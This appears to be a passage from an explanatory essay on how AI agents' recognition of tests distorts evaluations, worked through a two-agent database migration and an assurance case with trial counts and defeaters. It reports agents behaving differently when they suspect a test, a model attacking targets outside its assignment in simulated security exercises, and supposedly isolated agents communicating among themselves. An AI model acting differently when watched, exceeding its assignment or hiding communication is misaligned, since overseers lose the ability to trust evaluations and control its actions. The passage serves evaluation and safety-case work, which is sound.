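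She also can't assume that an agent behaves better when it recognizes a test. OpenAI has observed that a model may correctly spot an alignment test and still guess wrongly what the test rewards, for instance by deciding that it should follow every instruction. An agent may also become careless because it thinks nothing is at stake. In simulated security exercises run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment. It often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated, but the institute couldn't tell how far that explained the attacks. In the migration, A might commit during tests because it thinks they measure cooperation, or hold back because it thinks they measure caution.

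Evaluators have begun to discount their own results because models may recognise that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Given these rates and only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to give any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

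More realistic tests help somewhat. The clues that models mention include rigid formatting and benchmarks they remember from training, and a developer can remove both. For example, she might drop the payoff table and describe a failed migration as an ordinary work ticket would. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) suggests that removing these clues helps less with larger models, which rely more on context.

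OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. It kept each conversation up to the last turn, had the new model, Astra, write that turn, and used a language model to imitate the tools. When a judge compared the imitation with the original, it picked the imitation as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning still showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the replays, against 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. The method is harder to apply to two agents, A and B, because if A does something new in the replay, B's recorded messages no longer fit what A did.

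The 0.76% comes from real work, so some agents evidently mistook real tasks for tests. An agent that makes this mistake on a real night might migrate alone because it believes the databases are fake.

### Agents that expect their partners to recognise it

With two agents, A's choice can depend on whether it expects B to think the night is a test. Suppose A believes that B commits 95% of the time when B thinks the night is a test, because nothing is at stake, and 60% of the time otherwise. In the developer's trials, A thinks there is a 0.5 probability that B thinks the night is a test. A therefore puts the probability that B commits at 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.775, just above the threshold of 0.75, and commits. On a real night, A thinks that probability is only 0.1, so A's estimate that B will commit falls to 0.635 and A holds back.

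This problem doesn't depend on whether A itself believes the night is real, so the trials would mislead the developer even if she found no sign in A's reasoning that it suspects a test. She can check for the problem by telling A in some trials that B has seen proof that the databases are live, then comparing how often A commits in those trials and in the rest.

Agents in a simulation sometimes wonder about the other participants. *Trilemma* (2026) places agents in a simulated workplace and uses other models to search their reasoning for signs that they recognize it as simulated. One category covers doubts about whether the people involved are real, such as "Are Alice and Carol actual AI agents too?" The study examines how agents balance honesty against confidentiality and finishing the job, so it doesn't measure whether such doubts change how they cooperate.

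B's model may affect how real the night seems to A. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, every judge model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, and the identity of the writing model accounted for about 11% of the variation in ratings. The judges only read finished conversations, but if a participant reacts the same way, changing B's model would change both B's behaviour and A's guess about whether anything is at stake.

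### An assurance argument for the migration

In safety engineering, an assurance case is a structured argument that a system is fit for a stated use, with evidence attached to each step. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes among its types of claim those that hold only under specific constraints, and the developer should make hers of that type:

With the current versions of A and B and their current prompts and message channel, both agents migrate when the format has passed its tests and A's message arrives, and an agent does not migrate when it has good reason to doubt the other.

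The procedure uses the single message from earlier, with automatic replies turned off. A sends it once the format has passed, then commits. B commits if the message arrives.

She first decides how much a failed migration may cost. In the original payoffs a lone migrator scores 0. Suppose she builds a rollback that quickly returns a half to the old format, whether the partner stayed behind or the new format turned out to be faulty, and an agent that has to use it scores s. With q as the probability that the migration succeeds, committing is worth 4q + s(1 − q) and holding back is worth 3. Committing is then at least as good when

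q ≥ (3 − s)/(4 − s).

With s = 0 this is the familiar 0.75, and with s = 2 it is 0.5.

Success requires that the format is sound, that the message arrives and that B then commits. The chance that at least one of these fails is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure. Suppose 60 earlier conversions passed the same tests and none had a fault, and the last 60 messages all arrived. By the 3/n rule, conversion and delivery each fail at most about 5% of the time. With s = 0, the total may not exceed 25%, which leaves 15% for B, and 19 trials without a failure are enough to show that B fails less often than that. With s = 2, B has 40% left, and 6 trials without a failure are enough.

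| Score after a failed migration | Probability of success needed | Clean trials needed with B | Room for error after 60 clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 19 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 12 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 6 | 0.35 |
| 2.9 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.76 |

The last column matters most for deployment. If B also passes 60 clean trials, the probability of success is at least 0.85. With s = 0, committing would become a mistake if a change she failed to foresee lowered that figure by slightly more than 10 percentage points. With s = 2, the drop would have to be more than 35 points. With the rollback in place, the agent that put B's probability of committing at 0.775 in tests and 0.635 on a real night would commit both times.

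She chooses s = 2 and keeps the 60 trials, because the company doesn't want a lone migration every few nights even if each one is cheap. Each of the three limits has 95% confidence, so their joint confidence is only guaranteed to be at least 85%. About 80 clean cases of each kind would raise that guarantee to 95%.

Next, she lists what has to be true and matches each item with evidence. Direct questions, reasoning text and probes can help her explain a failure, but she bases the argument on records and choices.

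| What must hold | Evidence | Result that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The format is sound | 60 earlier conversions that passed the same tests | Faults in more than 5% of conversions |
| A's message arrives | Channel logs | More than 5% of messages lost |
| Both agents commit when it does | 60 joint trials with the deployed versions and prompts | Any trial in which either holds back |
| A expects B to commit | Trials in which she tells A that the channel now delivers 40% of messages | A still commits |
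| B expects A to commit after sending the message | Trials in which she tells B that A backed out after 7 of its last 10 messages | B still commits |
| A expects B to take the message as a sign that A will commit | Trials in which she tells A that B received the message without the line about the plan | A still commits |
| B expects A to think that the message arrived | Trials in which she tells B that A has just seen a warning that most messages are going missing | B still commits |

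The last two expectations are second order. If any of the last four rows gave a bad result, half of the claim would still hold. The agents might still migrate together reliably, but out of habit, and she could no longer expect them to stop when circumstances changed. She should fix the number of trials in advance, because the limits in her argument no longer hold if she adds trials only after seeing a failure.

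The table stops at the second order, and Weinstein and Yildiz's theorem implies that even a longer table could not rule out a decisive doubt at some higher order. Turning off the replies removes the best-known source of such doubts. She also puts the same rule in both prompts and tells each agent that the other has it. She then states, as an assumption rather than a finding, that no other source is strong enough to use up the 0.35.

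She must also assume that the agents see the payoffs as she does, including the rollback, that the trials resemble real nights in the length of the logs and the wording of the tickets, and that the agents can communicate only through the channel she measured. Assumptions like the last one can be badly wrong. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating with one another.

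A defeater is a reason to doubt a step in an assurance case. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) tabulates the defeaters for a safety case about AI agents inside a company and marks several as open. An open defeater means that the case needs more evidence or argument at that point, not that it will fail. The paper marks one of the open defeaters, that long use of agents may change how employees behave in unforeseeable ways, as something no further evidence could settle.

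The developer should list test recognition as an open question in her table. The best evidence on it will come from real nights, and the rollback makes the risk of running them acceptable. She can start with a small table of customer records and compare the agents' choices with those they made in the trials. If B failed to commit after 4 or more of the first 20 messages it received, she would have to reject the claim, because a 5% failure rate would produce that many failures less than 2% of the time. Twenty nights could still be too few to detect a smaller change.

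The argument also stops holding if somebody replaces the model behind B. The evidence about the format and the channel still stands, but she needs to rerun the joint trials and test all four expectations again. She should have A's harness notify A that its partner has changed, and until the new trials are done, A should treat B's old record as a different agent's.
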